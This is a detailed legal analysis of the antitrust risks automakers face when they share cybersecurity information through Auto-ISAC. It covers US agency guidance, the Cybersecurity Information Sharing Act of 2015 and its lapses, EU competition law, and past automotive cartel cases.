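The department thought these limits "should be sufficient to avoid any threats to competition". It added that the exchange could even help competition if it made security cheaper and consumers benefited.

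The limits are harder to apply when the flaw is in a named product. If one power company tells the others that a certain control system accepts commands without a password, it is sharing security information that will also reduce the vendor's sales. EPRI ruled out recommendations in favor of a vendor, and a factual warning is not one. If someone at the meeting then asks which competing system to buy instead, the companies are discussing purchasing. The prudent course is to describe the flaw and let each company choose its own equipment.

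The Justice Department sent its first letter after the 2014 statement to CyberPoint International on 2 October 2014. CyberPoint ran TruSTAR, a platform for sharing reports of attacks. The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014) explains that members submitted these reports anonymously. Each report contained technical information, the attack's targets and context, and possible remedies. Other members could then question the sender in a closed forum, where both sides remained anonymous.

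To join the forum, members needed a Dun & Bradstreet business identification number, good standing with government, and a minimum level of technical performance. They also had to certify that they would not exchange competitively sensitive information or try to coordinate prices. The department concluded that competitive harm was unlikely because the information was very technical, the members had made these commitments, and they would not exchange prices, costs, output or capacity. It expected consumers to benefit from cheaper and more efficient network security.

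The two letters and the statement cover most of what Auto-ISAC's members share. Indicators, threat intelligence and incident reports fit the 2014 definition. That definition does not list vulnerabilities, but EPRI's program included them, and TruSTAR's reports included remedies. TruSTAR's anonymous reports and follow-up questions also resemble Auto-ISAC's portal. The resemblance helps a lawyer assess the risk, but each letter concerns only the arrangement its applicant described, so an automaker that discussed launch dates in a working group couldn't rely on what EPRI promised in 2000.

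### Private plaintiffs and states can still sue

In the statement and the letters, the agencies explain how they intend to use their powers, but they do not grant immunity. A business review letter gives only the department's present intentions, which a later administration may not share. The National Law Review stressed in 2014 that companies still had to check how a sharing program worked in practice as well as on paper.

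Private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases, and those who win can recover three times their losses. A car buyer or an excluded supplier could therefore sue over an exchange that the Justice Department thinks harmless. The agencies' view might help the defendants persuade a judge, but the judge would not have to follow it. Business groups were aware of this, and Wiley Rein noted that industry continued to ask Congress for protection against lawsuits. Congress provided an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act).

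State attorneys general can also act independently of the Justice Department. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court meanwhile allowed a bipartisan group of states to continue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

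Courts in such cases have focused on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information. Two federal appeals courts made liability depend on this within 11 months, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). A security center also pools competitors' non-public information, but it doesn't use it to recommend prices, so these decisions should put the center at risk only if the pool includes commercial data.

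Plaintiffs are also challenging alleged agreements between rivals to act together. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. The 2014 statement does not cover this kind of joint decision about what to develop and when.

### The guidelines behind the statement are gone

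The 2014 statement takes much of its framework from the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in 2000. They withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, as the FTC confirms. They said the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance to the public", according to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* gives their two main reasons: the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, and their methods of analysis were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ request public comments* reports that the agencies offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law.

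The Justice Department had already withdrawn other guidance in February 2023, when it dropped policy statements on health care that included safe harbors for exchanging information. Companies in other industries had treated these as generally applicable, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a submission from the technology policy think tank ITIF. The agencies had encouraged that view by noting, in a footnote to the 2014 statement, that the health care guidelines had been applied in other fields.

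The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement itself, and its main argument does not depend on the guidelines. It relies on the rule of reason, which courts developed and the agencies cannot withdraw. But companies no longer have an up-to-date account of how the agencies would apply that rule. A lawyer can still cite the statement and the two letters as evidence of the agencies' reasoning, but with less confidence than in 2015, when carmakers founded Auto-ISAC.

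The old guidelines presumed a collaboration lawful if its participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. That presumption would have been little help to carmakers anyway, because Toyota, General Motors, Ford and Honda all joined Auto-ISAC and together account for far more than 20 percent of US car sales.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, suggesting information and data sharing among other topics, and accepted comments until 24 April. They were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued one by late November. That month the Chamber asked antitrust experts whether AI companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons should have an exemption. Most opposed one but thought guidance would help, and one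 asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters. For a security center whose plans differ from EPRI's or CyberPoint's, such a letter may be the best reassurance the department can give.

### The European test

Many of Auto-ISAC's members also sell cars or parts in Europe, where the legal test is slightly different. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement. Exchanging information can count as one if it could reduce uncertainty about what competitors will do, according to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), which draws on the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

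Under those guidelines, technical issues that concern an industry in general are usually not "commercially sensitive" (roughly the European equivalent of "competitively sensitive"), so a warning about a widely used chip should be acceptable. Future product characteristics can be commercially sensitive, and the Commission has applied the rule to carmakers that exchanged them.

Some exchanges restrict competition "by object", meaning their content and context reveal enough harm that the authority doesn't have to prove any effects. In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined 14 banks 225 million euros for exchanging information about their lending, including future credit spreads, without alleging a separate agreement on prices. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that such an exchange can be a restriction by object. In other cases the authority must show actual or potential effects.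 Companies can defend a restrictive exchange under Article 101(3) if it produces real efficiencies, consumers gain more than they lose, the restriction goes no further than necessary, and substantial competition remains.

Under European law, a single meeting can be enough for an infringement. If a rival's engineer reveals a launch date in a working group, the law presumes that the listeners will use it unless they publicly distance themselves or report it to the authorities. Staying silent is therefore risky even for a company that never asked for the information.

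European authorities also consider the companies left out of an exchange. Insurers in an Irish data pool for detecting fraudulent claims held 98 percent of their market, and the Commission was concerned that rivals without access would be at a disadvantage. A security center that covers most of an industry could face the same complaint if it refused membership to a competitor without good reason.

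Under the European rule, an exchange falls outside the prohibition if the law requires it, but not if authorities merely encourage it. The US road safety regulator encouraged carmakers to set up Auto-ISAC but did not require it, so under that rule the members would still be responsible for what they exchange.

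## What the 2015 Act protects and where it stops

In December 2015, four months after the carmakers incorporated Auto-ISAC, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 Act). *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Karp, 2016) divides the Act into two parts. The first authorizes companies to monitor and defend their own computer systems. The second protects companies that voluntarily share certain security information with the government or each other, and includes an exemption from antitrust law.

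### How an exemption differs from guidance

The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption changes the law, so it binds judges and private plaintiffs, unlike the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement. Under the U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies and other private bodies do not break antitrust law when they exchange certain information for cybersecurity purposes.

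If a car buyer sues two automakers over an information exchange that the Act's antitrust exemption covers, the judge does not apply the rule of reason, and the buyer loses even if the exchange reduced competition. The Act's definition of "antitrust laws" includes the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. It also includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law, so a state attorney general can't get around the exemption by suing under a similar state law.

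The exemption is firmer than guidance, but it applies only to what its definitions cover. Ordinary antitrust law applies to anything else in the same conversation, which may still be legal. The exemption also has no effect in Europe, where the Commission could investigate the same exchange under Article 101.

### The four main definitions

Congress moved most of the Act's definitions to another part of the code in 2022. Three of these four come from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), and the fourth combines that text with an older law:

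- A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things. They include suspicious probing of a system, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, malicious remote control, and the actual or potential harm from an incident. Other attributes of a cybersecurity threat also count, unless another law prohibits disclosing them.
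- A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure, signature or technique, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.
- A cybersecurity purpose is the purpose of protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability.
- An information system is a discrete set of information resources organized to collect, process, maintain, use, share, disseminate or dispose of information. Congress took this definition from section 3502 of title 44 and added industrial control systems.

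The Act defines "indicator" much more broadly than engineers do. Threat intelligence, vulnerability reports and large parts of incident reports can all be indicators. Advice on mitigation can be a "defensive measure", so all four kinds of information that Auto-ISAC asks its members for can qualify for protection.

The word "necessary" excludes most commercial details. In the invented example of the telematics unit, other automakers need the chip's model and software version to recognize the flaw. They don't need to know how many units automaker A buys, or that its next model will be late. A supplier's name is harder to classify. If engineers can find the faulty part only by knowing who made it, the name is probably necessary.

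Congress also excluded actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service or license. If a driver installs unapproved software on a dashboard screen and violates only the license agreement, automakers can't treat the driver as a cybersecurity threat and share information about the case under the Act.

### Whether a car's internal network is an "information system"

The Act covers a flaw in a car's electronics only if the car's network, or some part of it, is an "information system". The Act's definition of that term does not mention vehicles.

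The Act's wording fits a modern car well, since the car's control units collect sensor readings, process them and share the results over a network. The industrial control systems that Congress added include programmable logic controllers, which read sensors and operate machinery much as a brake controller does.

A plaintiff could answer that the older definition comes from a law on federal paperwork, written with records in mind. The plaintiff could add that Congress would not have needed to mention industrial control systems if that definition already covered computers that move machinery, and that a family car is not industrial. But legislators often add examples to remove doubt, and these examples suggest that they wanted to protect computers that control physical equipment. The government's response team for industrial control systems also published advisories on the Jeep's radio and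 Continental's telematics units, though it was not interpreting the Act when it did so. The reading that includes cars is stronger. There is much less doubt that the Act covers an automaker's office computers, its factory controllers and the servers that communicate with its cars.

The Act lets a company monitor its own information systems but requires written consent to monitor anyone else's. Once a car is sold, it belongs to the buyer, so an automaker that wants the Act's protection for monitoring traffic inside the car needs the buyer's written consent.

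The definition of a defensive measure similarly excludes a measure that makes someone else's system unusable without the owner's consent. When Nissan offered to deactivate its vulnerable telematics units in 2017, owners could accept or refuse. If Nissan had disabled them all remotely without asking, that would not have qualified as a defensive measure.

### Conduct that stays illegal

The exemption is subject to section 1507(e), under which nothing in the Act permits price-fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolizing, boycotting, or exchanging price or cost information, customer lists, or information about future competitive planning.

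The clause leaves the listed conduct subject to ordinary antitrust law and creates no new offenses. An automaker that reveals its launch date in a vulnerability report can't use the Act to defend that part of the report.

The clause can also conflict with the definition of an indicator, which includes the harm an incident caused. Suppose ransomware stops a factory and the automaker tells its rivals that it lost 40 million dollars. That figure describes harm, but if the automaker breaks it down into labor and parts per vehicle, its rivals learn how much it spends to build each car. A careful lawyer would leave the breakdown out, since other companies can prepare for ransomware without it.

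### Protection from lawsuits and its conditions

Companies that share security information also risk lawsuits unrelated to competition. A driver might sue because a shared log revealed a journey, or a supplier might claim that a report damaged its business. *Protection from liability* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private entities for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, provided they did so in accordance with the Act.

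This protection is narrower than the antitrust exemption, which also covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. The liability section does not mention assistance. If Ford lent Toyota two engineers to investigate an intrusion, the exemption would cover their help, but the liability section would cover only the indicators and defensive measures that the companies exchanged.

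The Act also does not protect an automaker from lawsuits over the product itself, so a driver whose brakes failed can still sue. It does not require companies to share warnings or act on them. A company that reads an alert about its own modem and does nothing has not violated the Act, though other laws may still require it to act.

The protection comes with several conditions. Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information that isn't directly related to a threat and remove what it finds, or use software that does so. This duty covers only information that the company knows, at the time of sharing, is about a specific person or identifies one. In a log from a hacked car, the company would normally have to remove the driver's name and home address but could keep the attacker's internet address. The duty is less clear for a vehicle identification number, because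 an automaker can often match it to an owner but most recipients can't.

The company must also protect indicators against unauthorized access, and a recipient must obey any lawful restrictions the sender sets. The duty to obey these restrictions gives the Traffic Light Protocol's labels some legal weight. If an automaker posts an alert labeled amber and a recipient publishes it, the recipient has probably broken the Act's conditions and may lose its own protection for passing the information on. Contributing reports does not give a company the right to receive similar information in return.

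A company that sends indicators to the federal government gets further protections. According to the U.S. Code, the government may not release the indicators in response to freedom of information requests, and the company keeps any trade secret protection. Regulators may not use the indicators for enforcement against a company's lawful activities, but may use them to help develop cybersecurity rules. To keep its liability protection, a company generally has to submit indicators through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, though it can also discuss a threat directly with its own regulator.

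### Four test cases

A malware signature is the easiest case because the Act's definition of a defensive measure explicitly lists signatures. A signature can also be an indicator, since it identifies an attack. Companies that exchange signatures to protect their networks get both the antitrust exemption and the liability protection.

The Act covers a flaw in a brake controller only if the flaw concerns security. It defines a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. If the controller accepts forged commands from an intruder, the flaw should qualify, provided that the car's network is an information system. If the brakes lose pressure in cold weather, they are dangerous, but no one has defeated a security control, so the Act does not apply. Some faults are harder to classify. For example, a controller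 might crash when another part accidentally sends it a garbled message, and an attacker might be able to send the same message deliberately. The definition requires only that the flaw "could" help an attacker, so engineers who have worked out such an attack have a good argument that the Act covers the flaw.

For the third case, suppose an automaker writes an account of a ransomware attack. An intruder phoned the help desk, which reset a password without checking who was calling. The security team had asked for better checks that spring, but the finance director had refused to pay for them. The factory lost nine days of production, and the company now plans to build its next model elsewhere.

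Much of this account qualifies. The help desk's procedure is a security vulnerability, because the definition includes procedures, and the phone call is a method of tricking a legitimate user. The lost production is harm from an incident. An event that only "imminently" endangers a system also counts as an incident under the Act, so an account of a near miss could qualify too. The finance director's refusal is harder to include, because nobody needs to know about it to understand the vulnerability. The automaker could argue that sharing it helps other companies prevent attacks and is therefore "assistance", but that argument would support only the antitrust exemption. The plan to move production is future competitive planning and has no protection.

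In the last case, several automakers jointly decide to drop a supplier whose radio is insecure. The Act allows them to tell each other about the flaw, and they might call the joint decision mitigation. But the exemption would not protect that decision, because section 1507(e) lists boycotting among the conduct the Act does not permit.

| Case | Indicator or defensive measure? | Antitrust exemption? | Liability protection? |
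|---|---|---|---|
| Malware signature | Yes, possibly both | Yes | Yes |
| Brake controller flaw that an attacker could use | Yes, if the car's network is an information system | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Brake controller fault unrelated to security | No | No | No |
| Account of management failures | In part | For the qualifying parts, and perhaps for advice | For the qualifying parts only |
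| Joint decision to drop a supplier | No, though information about the flaw may be | No | No |

The Act therefore works best for the technical material that antitrust law was least likely to prohibit anyway. As long as the Act is in force, its main benefit to an automaker is certainty, since the company's lawyers don't have to predict how a court would apply the rule of reason to sharing a malware signature.

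### Two lapses and three extensions

The Act was set to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it in time. The federal government shut down the next day, and the Act remained lapsed for six weeks. Congress has since extended it three times, each time in a government funding bill.

| Dates | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original term |
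| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | No renewal before the shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Funding bill that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Renewal came four days late |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Stopgap funding bill |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the dates of the first lapse and extension. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) gives the dates of the second lapse, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) confirms the extension to 30 September 2026. The stopgap bill then passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48,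 according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

Support for the Act is broad, but Congress has not agreed on a longer renewal. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle because he wants the renewal to address free speech concerns. The House included a ten-year renewal in its annual defense bill, which it passed 216 to 212 in July 2026. On 1 November, 35 trade associations urged congressional leaders to keep that provision in the final bill, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. The Senate had not yet passed its own version of the bill. As of 23 November, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress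 Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Under the Act's expiry clause, its provisions still apply to authorized actions taken before it expired. Sharing information during a lapse is riskier. The February 2026 renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a post from the law firm Wiley Rein ("CISA 2015" is a common abbreviation for the Act). But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a report could not have known that Congress would do this.

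### Did companies share less during the lapse?

Lawyers expected that companies might share less when the Act lapsed. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that sharing "may be chilled" without the antitrust and liability protections. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* later reported that the lapse appeared to have had a limited effect on sharing, but gave no figures. Neither source compares the number of reports before and during the lapse, so there is little evidence either way.

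If sharing did hold up, it may have been because companies expected Congress to renew the Act soon, or because their existing membership agreements and the 2014 statement reassured them. Six weeks is too short to show what would happen if the Act expired permanently. Even a recorded fall in reports to the government would be hard to interpret, because the shutdown happened at the same time.

The trade associations lobbying for renewal make stronger claims. In a July 2026 letter, they told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. They may be right, since the program depends on companies giving information to the government, but a lobbying letter is not evidence of what companies did in 2025.

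### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The Federal Advisory Committee Act also generally requires companies that advise the government as a group to meet in public and make their records available. An open meeting about an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The Department of Homeland Security used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) to let officials and companies meet privately. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act made this legal by letting the department's secretary exempt advisory bodies from the open-meeting rules.

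In November 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that CIPAC would continue (*Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2024). The department disbanded it a few months later, in early 2025, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026). FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) notes that the government and industry had no formal framework for coordinating on critical infrastructure security for more than a year. Auto-ISAC's members could still talk to each other, because a private meeting of companies that isn't advising the government does not need this exemption.

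The department announced a successor at the end of June 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA said the new body would draw on lessons from CIPAC and include a wider range of organizations (*CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, carried by HSToday). It consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils, which advise the Homeland Security Secretary through CISA's director (Rural Health Information Hub, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience*, 2026). ANCHOR-CI's first term is two years, and the Secretary can extend it under section 871 (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026).

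Section 871 can keep a council's meetings private, but it provides no antitrust exemption or protection from lawsuits. An automaker that describes a modem flaw to its rivals in an ANCHOR-CI council depends on the 2015 Act for both. If the Act lapses, the council can still meet privately, but ordinary antitrust law applies to what the companies tell each other there.

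## Auto-ISAC's own antitrust safeguards

The 2015 Act does not protect talk about prices, product plans or boycotts, and Congress has let it lapse twice. Auto-ISAC's members therefore need their own rules to keep such talk out of the exchange, and only some of those rules are public.

### Which rules are public

Auto-ISAC publishes a short antitrust statement, its membership criteria, its terms for outside partners and a description of how it handles reports. It does not appear to publish its bylaws, member agreement, operating rules or code of conduct. The member agreement and operating rules do exist, because Auto-ISAC's *Privacy Policy* says they govern use of the members' portal. They may contain much stricter antitrust terms than the public statement, so safeguards missing from the statement may still apply in practice.

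Other organizations publish more than Auto-ISAC does. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing center, posts its full *Operating Rules* online. Two groups that develop shared vehicle technology also publish their antitrust rules. COVESA's *Antitrust Guidelines* apply to companies working on common software for connected cars, and the Car Connectivity Consortium's *Antitrust and Competition Law Guidelines* apply to companies that link cars with phones.

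| Organization | Topics it rules out | Rule on suppliers or vendors | Penalty for a breach | Lawyers' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-ISAC (public statement) | Prices, future product plans, anything a company considers sensitive or confidential | None | The meeting ends | A working group for legal executives |
| FS-ISAC | Prices, sales terms, company plans | No recommending a joint boycott or joint adoption of a product | Review by the board, possible expulsion and loss of fees | None in its antitrust rules |
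| COVESA | Prices, costs, product plans, timing and cost of research | No agreement to stop buying from a supplier | Disciplinary action | Independent counsel offers yearly training and approves minutes |
| Car Connectivity Consortium | Prices, profits, business plans | No talk that might look like an agreement not to buy | None stated | Counsel must approve exceptions |

### The statement at the start of a meeting

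Auto-ISAC put its antitrust statement on the second slide for its September 2023 monthly call. The statement barred participants from discussing anything their companies considered commercially sensitive or confidential, "such as pricing or future product plans". If anyone did, the organizers would have to end the meeting quickly.

Ending the meeting guards against a technical discussion drifting into business, and it helps listeners openly distance themselves from what was said, as European law expects. But they still know any launch date they have already heard.

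Taken literally, the statement forbids members from sharing the very flaws they join Auto-ISAC to hear about, because an unrepaired flaw is among the most confidential things an automaker knows. Members presumably take "confidential" to mean commercial secrets. But a rule that they have to read loosely every week is a poor guide in doubtful cases, such as whether they may share the date on which a corrected part will reach the production line.

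The statement also covers what people reveal but not what they agree to do. Ten engineers could comply with it and still agree never to buy a certain radio again, as long as they didn't mention a price or a future model. The statement addresses meetings, but the riskiest conversation at an annual summit may well take place over dinner. The Car Connectivity Consortium tells members to follow its own guidelines in informal conversations too.

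### Confidentiality, lawyers and staff

Auto-ISAC asks participants not to tell outsiders what was discussed at its meetings. Its detailed confidentiality terms are presumably in the unpublished agreements, but the rules of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's equivalent, give an idea of what such terms can contain. FS-ISAC treats unlabeled information as amber and requires members to keep following the labels after they leave. A member may hand over confidential material under a subpoena, but should warn FS-ISAC first if the law allows it.

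Terms like these keep attackers and journalists from learning about a flaw too early. They do little to protect competition, because a cartel benefits from secrecy as much as a security team does. They also don't specify what a recipient may do with a report inside its own company. For example, nothing in Auto-ISAC's public rules forbids a security engineer from telling the sales department that a rival's dealers will be busy with a large repair all summer. An automaker can prevent this by restricting the reports to its security staff.

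The members' lawyers have their own forum, the Legal Executive Working Group, one of 20 Auto-ISAC groups listed in *Cybersecurity Preparedness Through Collaboration* (Francy, Thompson and Garback, 2026). Its duties are not public. Michael King, a Continental lawyer who has chaired the group, said the goal was for members to weigh the risks and rewards of sharing and "make an informed decision", according to Auto-ISAC. Lawyers who know the exchange well can stop a legally risky discussion or reassure a colleague who is afraid to share something harmless, such as a malware signature. But they answer to their employers, so if every member would gain from an agreement to delay an expensive protection, they would have less reason to object than an outsider would. COVESA deals with this by requiring an antitrust counsel who neither works for nor represents any participant.

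Auto-ISAC's staff remove the sender's name from a report and rewrite it as an alert, so they can also remove a launch date or a unit cost before any rival sees it. Francy and colleagues, who work for Auto-ISAC, call it an "impartial information broker". Members don't have this protection when they talk directly to each other. Using an intermediary also doesn't make an exchange of commercial data lawful. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats even though it was an intermediary between the meat processors whose figures it compiled.

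### Security vendors and voluntary guides

To become an Auto-ISAC partner, a security vendor needs approval from the executive director and a standing committee, and must sign several agreements, including a non-disclosure agreement. Partners may not "overtly sell or promote" their products, but they may promote themselves by sponsoring Auto-ISAC's summit.

These limits make it harder for a vendor to learn of a member's weakness and then offer to sell it a fix. They do not protect the vendors that Auto-ISAC turns away. Its members' vehicles make up 99 percent of the cars and trucks on North American roads, so a partner gets to meet nearly every large customer in the market, an advantage its rejected competitors lack. The danger is greater if a member that sells security services, as Bosch does, helps decide which vendors to accept. FS-ISAC, by contrast, admits vendors as participants but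 keeps them out of its alert platform and its members' chat.

Auto-ISAC's best practice guides carry a different risk, because rivals that write common rules can use them to hold everyone's products to the same quality, whether good or bad. The guides are voluntary, and Auto-ISAC says they are not intended as standards and do not form a compliance framework. This protects a company that wants to do something different, but all the members could still decide, separately or together, that the level set by the guides is good enough.

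### The smog case of 1969

Two older disputes show how engineers can get their companies into antitrust trouble without discussing prices.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had worked together since the 1950s on devices to reduce air pollution from cars, and had agreed to license the patents to each other. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in this field and not to install any device before an agreed date. For example, it claimed that in 1961 they agreed to delay a device that captured crankcase fumes. They could have fitted it to 1962 models nationwide, but outside California they waited until the 1963 models.

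The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt. In the consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, they promised not to conspire to hold back pollution controls and not to exchange confidential information about those controls. The case never went to trial, so it shows what prosecutors found suspect but does not establish that the conduct was illegal.

Joint research can bring a useful device to market sooner, but the alleged harm came from the companies' promise to wait. Sharing technical information would have made that promise easier to keep, because each company could see the others' progress and had little fear of falling behind.

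### The AdBlue case of 2021

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about 502 million euros and BMW about 373 million, or 875 million together. Daimler had taken part too, but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission.

The case concerned diesel cars that inject a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies' engineers met regularly to discuss the system. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged sensitive information about both. Each company could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though the technology allowed it.

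The Commission found that this restricted competition by object. It was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement purely about technical development as a cartel. (The decision did not concern the software that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests, which was a separate scandal.)

The Commission did accept the engineers' joint work on a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for AdBlue and a shared software platform for dosing it. Unlike a common tank size, which limits how clean a car can be, a common filler neck lets drivers refill anywhere and leaves each company free to build a cleaner car than its rivals.

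Unlike the smog and AdBlue arrangements, a normal Auto-ISAC alert describes a flaw in cars already on the road, so it does not tell rivals how good the sender's next car will be. It also gives recipients a reason to act sooner, whereas those arrangements gave carmakers a reason to hold back. The difference shrinks when members compare plans. If automakers told each other how many years of software updates they would provide for future models, and all planned on eight, none would need to fear a competitor that offered twelve.

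### Members agree on a date for a fix

Suppose two automakers, A and B, have the same modem flaw. A can repair its cars in June, but B needs until October and asks A to wait.

B has a real security argument. Attackers can compare a car's old software with the new version to see what changed, so A's repair could show them how to break into B's cars. But if A waits, its own customers drive vulnerable cars for four extra months, and A gives up the advantage of being faster. Waiting would also come uncomfortably close to what the Justice Department alleged in 1969.

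The companies would be safer agreeing only on when to publish the details. A could then repair its cars in June with a brief, general notice, and both companies could publish a full account in October. Owners of B's cars would still run some risk, which B could reduce with a temporary measure such as filtering messages at the mobile carrier. If A independently decides to delay its repair for a few weeks because it judges that safer for drivers, it has made no agreement.

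Auto-ISAC's public statement would probably not prevent the riskier version. A repair date for existing cars isn't a price, and it isn't obviously a future product plan, so someone in the meeting would have to recognize the problem. The 2015 Act is also a doubtful defense, because a promise to delay a repair is hard to describe as information about the flaw or as help fixing it.

### Members compare what security costs

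A security chief who wants a larger budget would want to know what competitors spend. The public statement does not explicitly mention costs, and the 2015 Act does not protect exchanges of cost information. COVESA bans sharing cost data.

Sharing some figures carries more antitrust risk than sharing others. Last year's total security budget reveals little about the price of any car. The cost of a secure chip per vehicle is riskier to share because it is part of what the car costs to build. Sharing what each automaker pays a testing company is also riskier, because it could help the automakers bargain as a group and push the company's price down.

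A survey run by an outsider is the usual compromise. MEMA, the trade association for vehicle suppliers, allows confidential surveys on some topics that its members should not discuss in meetings. Under its *Antitrust Policy and Guidelines* (2023), lawyers review the questions and the results, and competitors may not use the results as a basis for discussing price-related terms.

An average hides individual answers only if enough companies reply. Suppose three automakers reply and the published average is $30 million. A company that spent $20 million can calculate that the other two spent $70 million between them. If it roughly knows one rival's budget, it can estimate the other's. With 20 participants, it would learn almost nothing about any one of them.

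### Several members drop the same supplier

Suppose an alert reveals a serious flaw in a supplier's radio, and within three months five automakers stop buying from that supplier. Their decisions are lawful if each automaker made its own, but they are a boycott if the automakers agreed to stop buying.

From outside, automakers' separate decisions to stop buying from a supplier look the same as a joint boycott. The supplier's lawyers would look for messages in which one automaker asked what the others planned to do, or for a working group that discussed alternatives. FS-ISAC reduces this risk by requiring each member to decide for itself how the information affects its purchasing. It also bars its staff, directors and committees from recommending a joint boycott. Auto-ISAC may have similar terms in its operating rules, but its public statement has none.

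The question has become more pressing because Auto-ISAC now helps members assess their suppliers. Its TRACK program provides a shared framework for these assessments and continuously monitors suppliers' internet-facing systems. In June 2026 the program was moving from a pilot into initial operation, according to Auto-ISAC's *Cybersecurity Is Dynamic So Learning Never Stops in Our Auto Community*. Auto-ISAC has also engaged BlueVoyant, a security vendor, to evaluate and monitor large numbers of suppliers, according to Automotive World's *BlueVoyant and Auto-ISAC partner to elevate third-party cyber risk management*.

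A shared assessment could save suppliers a lot of work, since they might answer one questionnaire instead of one from every customer. But a supplier could also lose many customers at once because of one bad result or one assessor's mistake. An agreed pass mark would be the riskiest feature, because automakers that promised to buy only from suppliers above it would have made a joint purchasing decision. The program is much easier to defend if suppliers know the criteria in advance and can correct errors, and if each automaker sets its own threshold.

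### A best practice becomes a ceiling

If a guide recommended ten years of security updates for every new car, companies that had planned on five might offer more. But a company that had planned on fifteen might cut back, since it could now tell customers and regulators that it follows the industry's best practice.

Companies may lawfully read the same guide and each decide to stop at ten, but it is illegal for them to agree to do so. US lawyers call an agreement to sell inferior products "product fixing", and courts have disagreed in the few cases about it. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About Product Fixing Risk* describes a case in which pasta makers agreed to use an inferior blend of wheat to avoid competing for the scarce better kind. An appeals court held that the agreement was automatically illegal. However, a federal court in California declined to apply that rule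 in a lawsuit over an alleged exchange of sensitive technical information among German carmakers.

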